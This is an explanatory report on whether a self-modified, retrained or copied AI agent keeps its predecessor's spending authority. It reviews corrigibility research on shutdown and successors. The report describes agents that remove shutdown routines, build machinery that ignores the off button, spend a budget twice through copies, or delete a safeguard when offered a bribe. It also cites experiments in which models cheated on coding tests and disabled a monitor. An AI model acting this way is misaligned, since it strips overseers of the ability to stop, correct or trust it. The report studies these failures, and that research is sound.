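# Whether a modified or successor AI agent inherits its predecessor's authority to act

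## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, running programs and placing orders. People and organizations give agents permission to do particular things on their behalf. Developers may later retrain an agent, or operators may swap its model for another, and some agents now edit their own code or build their own replacements. This report asks whether the system that acts after such a change still holds the permission given to the earlier one. Researchers in computer security, AI safety and legal philosophy have each worked on parts of this question.

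Suppose a firm lets a purchasing agent spend up to 100 units of money on laboratory supplies. The agent spends 40, then rewrites its own planning code, the part of the program that determines what to buy, from whom and when. Its logins still work, and the accounts show 60 units left. The question is whether the rewritten agent may spend them.

The firm chose the 100-unit limit when the agent had a particular planner. Perhaps the staff tried that planner on last year's orders, saw that it never bought from unknown sellers, and set the limit with that in mind. The agent now has a different planner, so its authority may not carry over, even though the firm has withdrawn nothing, the agent runs under the same name, and the change looks small.

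Small changes to the example favor different answers. If the developer retrains the agent overnight without the agent's involvement, a human organization has made the change, but it is not the firm whose money is at stake. An operator might instead keep the planning code, tools and logins but replace the language model. The agent would then look the same from outside, although the component that makes nearly every choice would be new.

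Or suppose someone copies the agent, and both copies start with a record showing 60 units left. If each may spend that sum, the firm can lose 160 units on a permission for 100. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses nearly the same case, in which an agent with a limit of 100 units produces two successors. Each passes every check when examined alone, but together they can spend 200. Last, suppose the agent writes a new purchasing program that shares no code with it, hands over the logins and shuts down. Few people would call the new program the same agent, though it may do the job just as the firm would like.

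The cases differ in who made the change, how much of the old system is left, and how many systems can act afterwards. It is not obvious which of these differences, if any, is relevant to the 60 units.

### The terms

*Authority* is the right to bring about certain effects on someone's behalf, as distinct from the ability to do so. An agent with a working login has the ability to spend 60 units, and quite possibly 6,000. Security engineers make a similar distinction between authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether policy, scope or delegation allows it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token, meaning a digital credential, and still lack authority for a specific request. So the fact that the rewritten purchasing agent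 can still log in does little to show that it has authority to spend.

A *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and who may correct it. In the example, the principal is the firm. Technical papers often use the word more broadly. Surapani and colleagues count five layers of principals: the human user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, apply the word to the agent itself, and Zhu and Wang apply it to each successive version of an agent. That usage suits access control, where a system needs a name for anything that can make a request. Here, the narrow sense is safer because the broader one makes it harder to distinguish the party a permission comes from and the party that uses it.

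A *grant* is a particular act of giving authority, with its scope, limits and conditions. The firm's grant had a scope (laboratory supplies) and a limit (100 units). It had no condition about changes to the agent, which causes much of the difficulty. A more careful firm might have listed the kinds of change that would leave the grant in force, which Zhang and Zhang call a *transition envelope*, and fixed a set of effects the grant can never exceed, which they call an *effect ceiling*.

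*Self-modification* is a change an agent makes to its own weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), code, memory, tools or instructions. Zhang and Zhang treat what a user authorizes as the model together with its *harness*, the surrounding instructions, planning loop, memory, tools and links to other agents. The definition of self-modification is broad because monitoring the model alone would miss changes to the parts of the harness that select and execute its actions.

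Surapani and colleagues give mundane examples. A coding agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do. A browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to the cookies that keep a user logged in. Neither change alters the model's weights, but in both cases the approved description no longer fits the running agent. Retraining by a developer is not self-modification, since someone else makes the change, but it leaves the firm with the same decision about the 60 units.

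The *predecessor* is the system before a change, and the *successor* is the system that acts after it, whether the successor is an edited version, a copy or a new build. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, also uses one word for such different things. It describes an initial agent that wants to make a more intelligent successor, and notes that the resulting problems can be thought of in terms of an agent that learns over time, an agent that makes a large improvement to itself, or an agent that is only trying to make a powerful tool.

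In their account, the initial agent is the principal, and the problem is whether the successor will serve its goals. The purchasing case adds a third party, the firm, which is the principal both before and after the change. A successor that serves its predecessor's goals perfectly might therefore still have no authority to spend the firm's money.

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction or shutdown by its principals and does not work against either. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, with a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Authors disagree about how much the word covers. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues framed it broadly in 2015 to include refraining from deception and tending to repair broken safety measures. The philosopher Elliott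 Thornley works with a narrower problem, in which an agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button and should not try to prevent or cause the button press.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that a corrigible agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable agent that is not corrigible.

An agent can be corrigible without having authority, or have authority without being corrigible, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern its relation to the people in charge of it. The rewritten purchasing agent may stop the moment the firm tells it to, and may buy the same goods from the same sellers as its predecessor did, even if the firm has not given it 60 units to spend. A reckless firm could also knowingly issue a new budget to an agent that resists shutdown, and that agent would be entitled to spend the money despite being incorrigible.

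Authorization research, which bounds what an agent may do, is connected to alignment research, which concerns what an agent will try to do. Surapani and colleagues locate the connection in revocation. A corrigible agent accepts that its principals may revoke, narrow or override its permissions, and a control layer outside the agent that enforces revocation achieves part of the same result. Surapani and colleagues also report that the two research communities have proceeded in parallel. Researchers in neither field currently state which guarantees the other can assume.

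### Competence, affordance and authority

Zhang and Zhang group the ways an agent can change into three dimensions. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is the set of actions its harness lets it attempt, so an agent with no file tool cannot even try to delete a file. Authority is the set of effects the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf.

Competence, affordance and authority can each change while the other two stay the same. If the new planning code can combine small orders so that 60 units buy more, competence has increased, but the order form and the spending limit haven't changed. If an operator connects a tool for bank transfers to an agent that could previously pay only by card at approved shops, affordance has increased, but the planner is no more competent and nobody at the firm has agreed to transfers. If the firm cuts the remaining budget from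 60 units to 20, authority shrinks even though the agent's code is unchanged.

In real systems the dimensions tend to change together, which causes the confusion. Zhang and Zhang imagine a coding agent that a user has authorized to diagnose a failing test. The agent saves some untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, replaces a local test routine with one that works over the network, and passes the next phase of the job to a sub-agent that releases software. If the original permission carries over, the evolved system can end up with access to the code repository, the network, stored credentials and the release process, even though the user evaluated only the original agent.

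The amount of authority a task requires can also change while the agent stays the same. Pushing code to a shared remote branch has more consequential effects than testing it locally, even if the model, harness and list of tools are identical. Similarly, the purchasing agent would need more authority if it moved from collecting quotes to placing binding orders.

On this account, an increase in competence does not by itself justify any increase in what the agent may do. If the agent becomes a better planner, the firm has a reason to consider giving it a larger budget, but the improvement does not itself increase the budget. Similarly, a good record is evidence that an agent will probably use authority well, but it leaves open whether a descendant should have that authority at all.

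Zhang and Zhang define authority by what the surrounding system will permit, but a system can permit things by mistake. Read literally, the definition would seem to count a 500-unit order as authorized if a faulty payment service let it through. Their formal model avoids this by having the user fix the outer limit in advance and by assuming that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected effect correctly. Where that assumption fails, what the software allows can differ from what the firm allowed, and authority in the sense of a right depends on the firm's decision.

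### Three meanings of "inherit"

The word "inherit" is also ambiguous. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026), a mathematical treatment of systems that developers fine-tune, distill or copy, distinguishes three meanings. "Inherit" can mean that the successor has a property the predecessor had, that somebody recognizes the successor as having that property, or that somebody authorizes the successor to hold a status or an obligation that was attached to the predecessor.

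Suppose the old purchasing agent never bought from unvetted sellers. The rewritten agent inherits this carefulness in the first sense if it never buys from them either, whether or not anyone has checked. It inherits the carefulness in the second sense when the firm's auditor runs some tests and records it as a careful buyer. This recognition can come late or be wrong. For example, a planner that is careful only with familiar products might pass a test made up of last year's orders. Inheritance in the third sense happens when the firm, or a rule the firm has adopted, puts the remaining 60 units at the successor's disposal. The third sense also covers obligations. If the old agent had promised a supplier an answer by Friday, somebody has to settle whether the new one owes it.

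Shkrob illustrates the gap with two copies that both preserve a disposition, though a governance arrangement may designate only one of them. Two copies of the purchasing agent could be equally careful, and the auditor could certify both, while the firm gives the budget to only one. The other copy would still meet the first two senses but have no right to spend anything.

The rewritten agent can inherit its predecessor's carefulness in the first sense without inheriting its budget in the third. Whether it inherits the budget depends on what the firm granted, which testing the agent cannot establish. A quick yes to the original question seems to infer the third sense from the first. The firm could, however, have made careful buying a condition of the grant. Evidence about the successor's behaviour would then bear on its authority, but only because of that condition.

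### Why the question has become practical

Agents that change themselves are now common enough to have their own literature. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of programs that write software, sorts the changes by what they alter: an agent's memory, skills, tools and context; its harness, workflow and arrangement with other agents; or the model itself. Some of these changes happen between versions, when a person could in principle stop and reconsider. Others, as Zhang and Zhang stress, happen while a single grant and a single login session are still active, so there is no natural moment to ask the firm again.

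AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while the model does most of the task itself. Anthropic found no area of the work it measured in which Claude operated fully autonomously. The figure does not show who decides what the resulting model may do, but someone at a company that builds models this way has to settle which of the old system's permissions the new one starts with.

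A blanket rule that every grant of authority survives a change to the agent, or that none does, would be simple but would cause problems. If every grant survives every change, Zhang and Zhang argue, later versions of the agent inherit excess authority unnoticed. If a grant is too narrow and rigid, a useful agent eventually cannot finish its work, or it asks for confirmation so often that people tire of considering the requests. Under the strictest such rule, a purchasing agent would have to go back to the firm each time it saved a note about a supplier's delivery times.

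## Why the first model of corrigibility did not carry over to successors

A firm that cannot tell whether its rewritten purchasing agent still holds the old budget might settle for knowing that it can stop whatever system is now running. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong drew on an earlier idea of Armstrong's and tried to build that assurance into an agent's goals. The method they examined could make an agent shut itself down on command, but it gave the agent no reason to make its successors stoppable.

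Soares and colleagues start from four informal requirements for a corrigible agent. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. It may therefore create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

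Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, explains why a shutdown routine (code that halts the program when someone presses a button) fails once an agent can edit its own code. Suppose the agent searches for ways to make paperclips and correctly predicts that the routine will one day reduce the number it makes. Deleting the routine is then another way to make more paperclips. The routine will reliably survive self-modification only if the agent's goal favors keeping it, so the problem becomes finding a goal that does.

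### A three-step model of shutdown

In the model, the agent first takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The first action can be almost anything, including hiding the button or writing a new program that keeps running on its own.

The agent chooses by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible course of events a number. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of those numbers with likelier outcomes counting for more. The programmers have two such functions to work with. U_N scores normal work. It is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button at all. U_S scores how well the agent has shut down. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single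 function U that meets five conditions:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to do so.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands".
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

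The obvious way to combine the normal and shutdown utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to give a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen reward makes the agent interfere with the button. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the chance of a press is 50%, and the reward for shutting down is 3. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 6.5. If it gives up 1 unit of normal work to cut the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 8.4, so it interferes. With a reward of 20, the incentive reverses. Leaving the button alone is worth 15, but giving up 1 unit to raise the chance of a press to 90% is worth 18.9. The agent might then do something harmful on purpose to persuade its programmers to press the button.

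A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives in this small case, but the reward would have to change whenever the value the agent expects from normal operation changed. If the agent won a lottery, for example, normal operation would be worth far more than 10, and an agent still offered 10 would again have a reason to avoid shutdown.

Successors also make shutdown harder to score. A program that switches itself off has not shut down in any useful sense if it has left behind another program that nobody can stop. Soares and colleagues therefore let U_S depend on the agent's first action as well as its last, so that U_S can give a very low score to an agent that built an unstoppable successor. The failure described below occurs even with that penalty.

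### Utility indifference

Armstrong's idea, *utility indifference*, is to make the agent expect the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, U equals U_N if nobody presses, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does. The correcting term is

f(a) = E[U_N given no press; a] − E[U_S given press; a]

Here E stands for expected value. The first part is the normal value the agent can expect after action a if nobody presses the button, and adding it makes up for the work the agent loses by shutting down. The second part subtracts the shutdown score the agent expects under U_S, so the agent has no reason to seek a press to get that score.

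The agent does shut down when told to. By the time it sees that the button has been pressed, it has already taken its first action, so no later choice can change f(a). The agent then picks its second action by U_S alone.

The agent ranks its first actions only by what they are worth when nobody presses the button, which is the substance of Theorem 4 in the paper. If somebody presses, the expected total for action a is the expected U_S score, plus the expected U_N score given no press, minus the expected U_S score. The two U_S terms cancel and leave E[U_N given no press; a]. If nobody presses, the expected total is also E[U_N given no press; a], by definition, so the chance of a press doesn't affect the total.

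That result removes the two kinds of interference in the arithmetic above, because the agent will no longer give up any normal value just to change the odds of a press. It also has an odd side effect, which Soares and colleagues illustrate with an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5, but the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin has then landed heads in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the agent values building the arm at 10 and builds it, which violates the third condition. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They thought a different way of calculating the expectations might fix it, but expected the trouble with successors to be harder to fix.

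### Machinery that ignores the button

In the paper's example, an agent is starting a construction project and has yet to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. The agent can write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, or it can leave that feature out.

Suppose that leaving the feature out (action A) saves a little programming time, so that A has a U_N value of 10.01 and including it (action B) has a U_N value of 10. If someone presses the button, A is a disaster because cranes and diggers keep running unattended. In that case, A has a U_S value of −1000 and B has a U_S value of 0.

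| First action | U_N, no press | U_S, press | f(a) | U_S + f(a), press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: machinery ignores the button | 10.01 | −1000 | 1010.01 | 10.01 |
| B: machinery obeys the button | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

For A, the correcting term is 10.01 − (−1000), or 1010.01. For B, it is 10 − 0, or 10. Adding each term to its U_S score gives 10.01 and 10, the same values as with no press, so the agent chooses A and gains 0.01 over B.

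The agent would still choose A if the disaster were worse or a press were almost certain. If U_S scored A at −1,000,000, f(A) would rise to 1,000,010.01 and the total would still be 10.01. A is ahead by 0.01 whether or not the button is pressed, so the chance of a press makes no difference. With A's original score and no correcting term, the agent would choose B once the chance of a press exceeded about 1 in 100,000. But it would then value B at 10 with no press and at 0 with a press, giving it a reason to keep people away from the button, which is the fault f(a) was meant to remove.

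Soares and colleagues state the general result as Theorem 6. Given two actions, the agent takes the one that scores higher on U_N, even if the difference is tiny and that action scores far worse on U_S. They apply the result to an agent that acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own source code, so the result covers both newly built successors and those made by editing the existing agent.

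Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in the correcting term and offers the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Because of that sign, anything that lowers the agent's expected utility under U_S raises the correction by the same amount. If a self-modifying agent deletes its own shutdown function, the result is terrible under U_S when someone presses the button, but the larger correction makes up for the loss.

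The agent would write the version with the halt feature if that version took fewer resources to write, because it has no preference for unstoppable machinery as such. But it will never spend extra resources on the feature, and safety features usually require them.

After the button is pressed, the agent chooses by U_S alone, so it would halt the machinery if it could, but action A has removed that option. The original program switches itself off as required while the machines keep running, so a tester who watched only that program would record a success.

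### What a stoppable successor should cost

Soares and colleagues think the problem is not specific to f(a), because the fourth condition (stoppable successors) is in tension with the fifth (otherwise maximize U_N). An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button has to choose A, since A scores higher on U_N. Any other correction that produced the same behavior before a press would lead to the same choice, and so would also fail the machinery test.

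The fifth condition therefore has to be relaxed, and someone must decide how far. It would seem sensible for an agent to give up 0.01 to make its machinery stoppable. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should be willing to spend, but do not settle the question. They reject the answer "at all costs", because an agent with that instruction might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

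Setting an intermediate limit on how much the agent should give up to keep the button working is also awkward. The agent would use U_N to measure that loss, but the programmers want the button because U_N may be wrong. If U_N greatly overrates fast construction, it will also overrate the loss from spending time on a halt feature.

Programmers could instead add a penalty to U_N for building machines that ignore the button. In the example, any penalty above 0.01 would make the agent choose B. Soares and colleagues consider such penalties, including one for constructing new agents without shutdown buttons, and find them generally unsatisfactory. The agent would still gain by finding something that did the work of a new agent but fell outside the penalty's definition of one. They compare adding these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with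 the heating coil.

I find the conflict between the two conditions more persuasive than the particular theorem.

The theorem concerns an idealized maximizer with one particular utility function, and Soares and colleagues present the model as a toy and expect the eventual framework to look quite different. But the conflict can arise for any agent that puts its task first when a safety feature makes it perform that task less well. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a related result, that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a class of problems in which the agent can, among other things, tamper with its own reward.

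### Armstrong's variant

Soares and colleagues analyzed a variation on Armstrong's technique. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes people who keep explosives ready to destroy an AI if it turns against them. The proposal was to make the AI indifferent to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that would almost certainly set off the explosives. Armstrong expected that an AI would keep this indifference when it redesigned itself, but warned that this assumption was "not automatically true" and that a self-improving system would need great care.

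*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extended the idea from shutdown to any change of goals. The programmers signal the agent to switch from an old goal to a new one, and there is a tiny chance that the signal will be permanently blocked. Before the switch, the agent acts as if the signal will be blocked and the old goal will remain forever. After the switch, it pursues the new goal. The correcting terms ensure that the agent gains nothing by hastening or resisting the change.

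Soares and colleagues say in one sentence, without proof, that this version avoids the machinery failure. They add that the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs, and so takes bad gambles. Although the signal nearly always gets through, the agent plans for the case where it is blocked, so it might bet everything it owns on that happening.

Armstrong concedes in a footnote to his own paper that the agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or could create subagents that lack it, though he thought a small tweak might help. The paper's formula supports the concession, because before the switch the agent picks the action with the highest expected value under the old goal, given that the signal fails, and the new goal does not affect the choice. If U_N is the old goal, U_S is the new one, and the construction figures stay the same when the signal fails,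 A again scores 0.01 higher.

### What the fourth condition leaves open

Later work has mostly kept the fourth condition in its original form. Nayebi calls it "corrigible progeny" and requires that subagents and successors respect shutdown commands. *Corrigibility Transformation* addresses it by extending its main method, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* excludes the preservation of control from its scope.

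Even if one of these repairs worked perfectly and the purchasing agent built only successors that obey shutdown commands, the condition would not cover a version that the developer retrains overnight, because the agent did not build that version. The condition also requires only obedience to shutdown commands, while the informal requirement behind it includes other kinds of correction. A new purchasing program could halt whenever someone pressed the button, ignore the firm's instruction to cut its remaining budget from 60 units to 20, and still satisfy the condition as written.

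The condition also does not address whether a successor may use its maker's permissions. The model contains actions, an observation and scores for outcomes, but nothing that represents a grant of permission.

A working version of the condition would still help people who design permission systems. According to Surapani and colleagues, authorization research assumes that an agent follows correctly placed outside controls, while safety research also considers agents that comply only when monitored. If successors reliably accepted shutdown, it would be safer to assume that they follow such controls.

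## What later corrigibility proposals guarantee about successors

Soares and colleagues left open how much an agent should give up to keep its successors stoppable. Several newer proposals correctly handle how an agent builds successors, but they all assume it is already settled who may correct the agent. None has a rule for whether a successor may use the permissions of the agent that built it.

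### An option to refuse

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025, revised 2026) treats successors in some detail. Hudson converts an agent's existing goal into one that accepts updates. An update is a change to the agent's goal, and shutdown counts as one.

In Hudson's main example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. On the way it must step on a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables the tile. Hudson wants the agent to walk straight to the target and shut down if a request comes. Simple incentives don't produce this behavior. An agent that cannot refuse requests does best by detouring to the button, while an agent with a large reward for shutting down does best by stepping back onto the tile until a request arrives.

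Hudson's remedy begins by letting the agent refuse updates at no cost. Each action becomes a pair: a move, and a decision to refuse (0) or accept (1) any update that arrives during the move. Once refusal is free, a detour to the button is a waste of time. Hudson then removes the reason to refuse by giving the agent a new reward:

R_C = Q(s, a_0) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(s, a_0) if it refuses them

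Here, s is the current situation, Q(s, a_0) is the total reward the agent expects under its original goal if it makes move a and refuses updates, and the bonus δ is a positive constant. The agent receives R_C as soon as it chooses, before the move happens, and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no future reward to protect.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, the tile requests shutdown 90% of the time and δ is 0.5.

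| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight, accept | 1 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the new goal, the agent walks straight and accepts. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by waiting on the tile.

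Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. The proof requires that the original goal place no intrinsic value on its own survival. The performance result also assumes that the world responds the same way to agents with different goals. In practice, the system's builders must also ensure that the agent loses at least a little by sabotaging the update system, because otherwise it would be indifferent to doing so.

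In one version of the grid, agents with the new goal accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile sent a request. None of the four comparison methods reached 10%. Agents that could not refuse learned to press the button in about 80% of runs. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. The rate fell to 1% when Hudson described the transformed goal to them. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks because they were still trying to pass the tests.

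### Extending the transformation to successors

None of those experiments had an agent build another agent. The basic transformation would fail the machinery example because the agent ranks its moves by their value when it refuses updates. By that measure, machinery that ignores the button is worth 10.01 and machinery that obeys it is worth 10, so the agent would prefer the first.

Hudson therefore adds an extension for sub-agents, successors and anything they create in turn. A goal is *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and every agent it gives a reason to create also has a recursively corrigible goal. The first of the extension's two parts gives the agent the option of refusing updates to all its descendants as well as to itself. Otherwise, the agent might prefer a successor that people can't stop, because they could redirect a stoppable one away from the task. The option makes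 both kinds of successor equally valuable to the agent, apart from any difference in the resources needed to build them.

To deal with the building cost, Hudson subtracts a penalty, δ_P, from the value of any action in A_NRC, the set of actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. The penalty is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values of Q, so no saving can make up for it. If the two machinery designs were the only options, a penalty of 0.02 would be enough, because the value of the unstoppable design would fall to 9.99 and the agent would write the halt feature.

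Theorem 3.6 states that the goal built this way is recursively corrigible, with no loss of performance until someone requests an update. In the proof, corrigibility follows from the basic result, and the penalty ensures that the agent never picks an action in A_NRC when it has an alternative. Hudson measures performance by the goal including the penalty, so the 0.01 that the agent gives up for the halt feature does not count as a loss.

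The weak point is that Hudson assumes the set A_NRC is known. Hudson leaves a full definition of "creating an agent" to other work and suggests that, for now, developers could approximate the set as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss a purchasing agent that writes a script to keep placing orders, or subscribes to someone else's ordering bot, without training anything. Soares and colleagues worried about the same kind of loophole in penalties for building agents without shutdown buttons. Hudson's version improves on those penalties in that the option to refuse leaves the agent with less to gain from a loophole.

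Hudson's definition of corrigibility covers only updates that arrive through "designated channels". The grid in the experiment had a second shutdown tile that was not designated, and Hudson wanted the agent to disable it. An agent can therefore meet this definition and still resist anyone who lacks access to a designated channel. Hudson leaves developers, regulators or oversight bodies to decide which channels to designate, who may use them and for which updates.

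Hudson also remarks that changing an agent's goal can be thought of as shutting the agent down and replacing it with another. If so, every correction an agent accepts produces a successor. When the developer retrains the purchasing agent through a designated channel and the agent cooperates, corrigibility has worked as intended, and the firm now has a new system with the old one's logins and 60 unspent units.

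### Other ways to make successors stoppable

In Nayebi's proposal, successors copy their maker's values. The agent scores its actions on five scales: deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and success at the task. The scales are weighted so that the task cannot outweigh safety. Suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the weights, in the order above, are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting for approval instead of acting raises the deference score from −1 to 1, a gain of 20 points. The agent waits because this gain exceeds the 19 points by which truthfulness, low impact and the task can together shift the total, and waiting does no harm to the off switch.

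Nayebi's model includes an action called "spawn" that starts a new agent from given code, weights or instructions. A corrigible agent may spawn only agents that are corrigible in every later round. To secure this, Nayebi defines "spawn" so that the new agent inherits the five scales. The theorem therefore assumes that the successor is corrigible. It adds a limit on how often imperfectly trained agents will fail, but that limit loosens with time. If the agent discounts each round by a factor of 0.9, one term in the limit grows from about 17 over 10 rounds to about 1,740 over 50.

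A developer who retrains the agent does not use the spawn action. An attacker could also overwrite the scales, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can then determine whether the altered agent will ever become incorrigible. The model includes only one human with an off switch and assumes that this person has the right to use it.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designs a safety layer that uses an agent's tendency to protect its own goals by making willingness to accept correction part of what it protects. In the main example, an agent running a factory gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car it makes until people press a button, and −2 for each one after that. A one-time reward when the button is pressed makes up for the lost reward, so the agent does not lobby to delay the press. The agent also avoids building successors with materially different reward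 functions, because they would make worse choices by its present standards.

In Holtman's simulation, the agent gave up this protection when offered enough in return. A visitor offered it free petrol cars if it would delete the one-time payment from its reward function. The agent refused 4 cars and accepted 6, and the altered version then lobbied to delay the button. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

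Holtman's agent can also build a second assembly line run by a sub-agent. With one further term in its reward function, the agent chooses a line that can be stopped over an equally expensive one that cannot. The term fails for a line that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function that applies after the button is pressed counts only finished cars. For such cases, Holtman assumes that an advanced agent will want to keep control of its sub-agents anyway, since it cannot be sure what it will need them for later. The agent would then have a way to stop the sub-agent, but the firm would have one only while the agent is still running and passes the order on.

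Holtman defines corrigibility in terms of "authorized parties" and comes closer than the others to representing a permission. In one design, an operations center regularly sends the agent a signed message renewing its permission to use its normal reward function. If the messages stop, the agent behaves as if someone had pressed the button. It is useful for a permission to lapse unless people renew it, but this one covers everything the agent does under that reward function, with no separate limit such as 60 units for laboratory supplies. If two copies of the agent received the messages, both would continue.

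Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) includes successors in its definition of shutdown. In the paper's model, a system has shut down only if all its sub-agents have too, so a program that switches itself off while its cranes keep running has disobeyed a shutdown request. The paper calls an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. First, it always shuts down when the human asks. Second, it ensures that the human asks whenever, on the information available, shutting down would be better than continuing. Third, it ensures that shutting it down would do no harm on average, which prevents it from making itself indispensable.

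Carey and Everitt also examine causal indifference, a method that Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent scores each action by adding its normal value if no shutdown request comes and its shutdown score if one does. It treats both cases as fixed, so it gains nothing by influencing the human's choice. In the machinery example, the unstoppable design scores 10.01 − 1000, or −989.99, and the stoppable design scores 10 + 0, or 10, so the agent writes the halt feature. Someone still has to choose the weight on the shutdown score, and too high a weight could bring back the problem of an agent that endlessly checks its own off switch. The method also gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

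Shutdown instructability holds only for a particular human and a particular interaction. If the firm's purchasing manager leaves, or a successor explains its plans less clearly, the old result no longer applies. The definition also permits some manipulation about matters other than shutdown. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. Such an agent would be under human control even though it held a permission it got by manipulation.

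Under Thornley's approach, the agent may prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long, so it has no preference for running longer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on this principle in 2026. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds where they could lengthen the game, and the training rewarded them for being equally likely to end up with each available length. Hudson objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, which can hurt its performance and falls short of corrigibility.

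The guarantee about successors depends largely on when a history ends. If it ends when the original program stops, the agent can compare two histories of equal length and prefer the one that leaves unstoppable machinery behind, for the extra 0.01.

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose dropping the separate task goal. Their agent's only aim is to empower its designated human principals to guide, correct and control it, and it does other work because they tell it to. This removes the conflict between finishing the task and keeping successors stoppable, because the agent has no independent interest in saving programming time. Potham and Harms suspect that such an agent would also try to become more corrigible. They offer a research plan but no proof, and they list whether corrigibility survives self-modification among the long-term problems.

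| Proposal | What it provides for successors | Whose corrections count |
|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | A proof that the agent avoids building incorrigible agents, given a list of the actions that do so | Anyone with access to a designated channel |
| Nayebi | A limit on failures, if every spawned agent inherits its maker's values | One human with an off switch |
| Holtman | A reason to preserve the reward function, and an assumed wish to control sub-agents | "Authorized parties" |
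| Carey and Everitt | A definition of shutdown that includes sub-agents | One particular human |
| Thornley | No separate condition | Whoever can press the button |
| Potham and Harms | A topic for future research | Designated principals |

### Newer commands and old grants

Potham and Harms propose testing whether a model follows a new instruction from its principal that conflicts with an earlier one. A corrigible agent should follow the new instruction, and the reason is relevant to earlier grants of authority.

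Suppose the firm tells the purchasing agent in March to buy gloves from one supplier, and in April to switch to another. If the agent kept to the March instruction because it came first, the firm could never change its instructions. If the agent counted instructions as votes, the firm would need thirty-one new instructions to reverse thirty reminders to use the old supplier. Either way the firm would lose its ability to correct the agent, so the agent has to follow the later command. It should do so even if that command is less well informed, for example because the staff have forgotten by April why they chose the first supplier. The agent need not obey instantly, but a delay of years would defeat the purpose.

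By the same reasoning, the firm can cancel the 100-unit budget at any time, and no successor can cite the old budget as grounds for refusing a new instruction. Even a promise that the budget would pass to every future version should not prevent cancellation, because an agent that used the promise to justify further spending would be resisting correction.

But the rule ranks one command against another, and in the case of the 60 units the firm has given only one, which set the budget. It has said nothing since the rewrite. Neither the agent's decision to rewrite itself nor the developer's decision to retrain it was a command from the firm. The firm may be silent because it still approves, or because nobody has told it about the new planner. A successor that estimated what the firm would want would be acting on its own guess rather than on an instruction.

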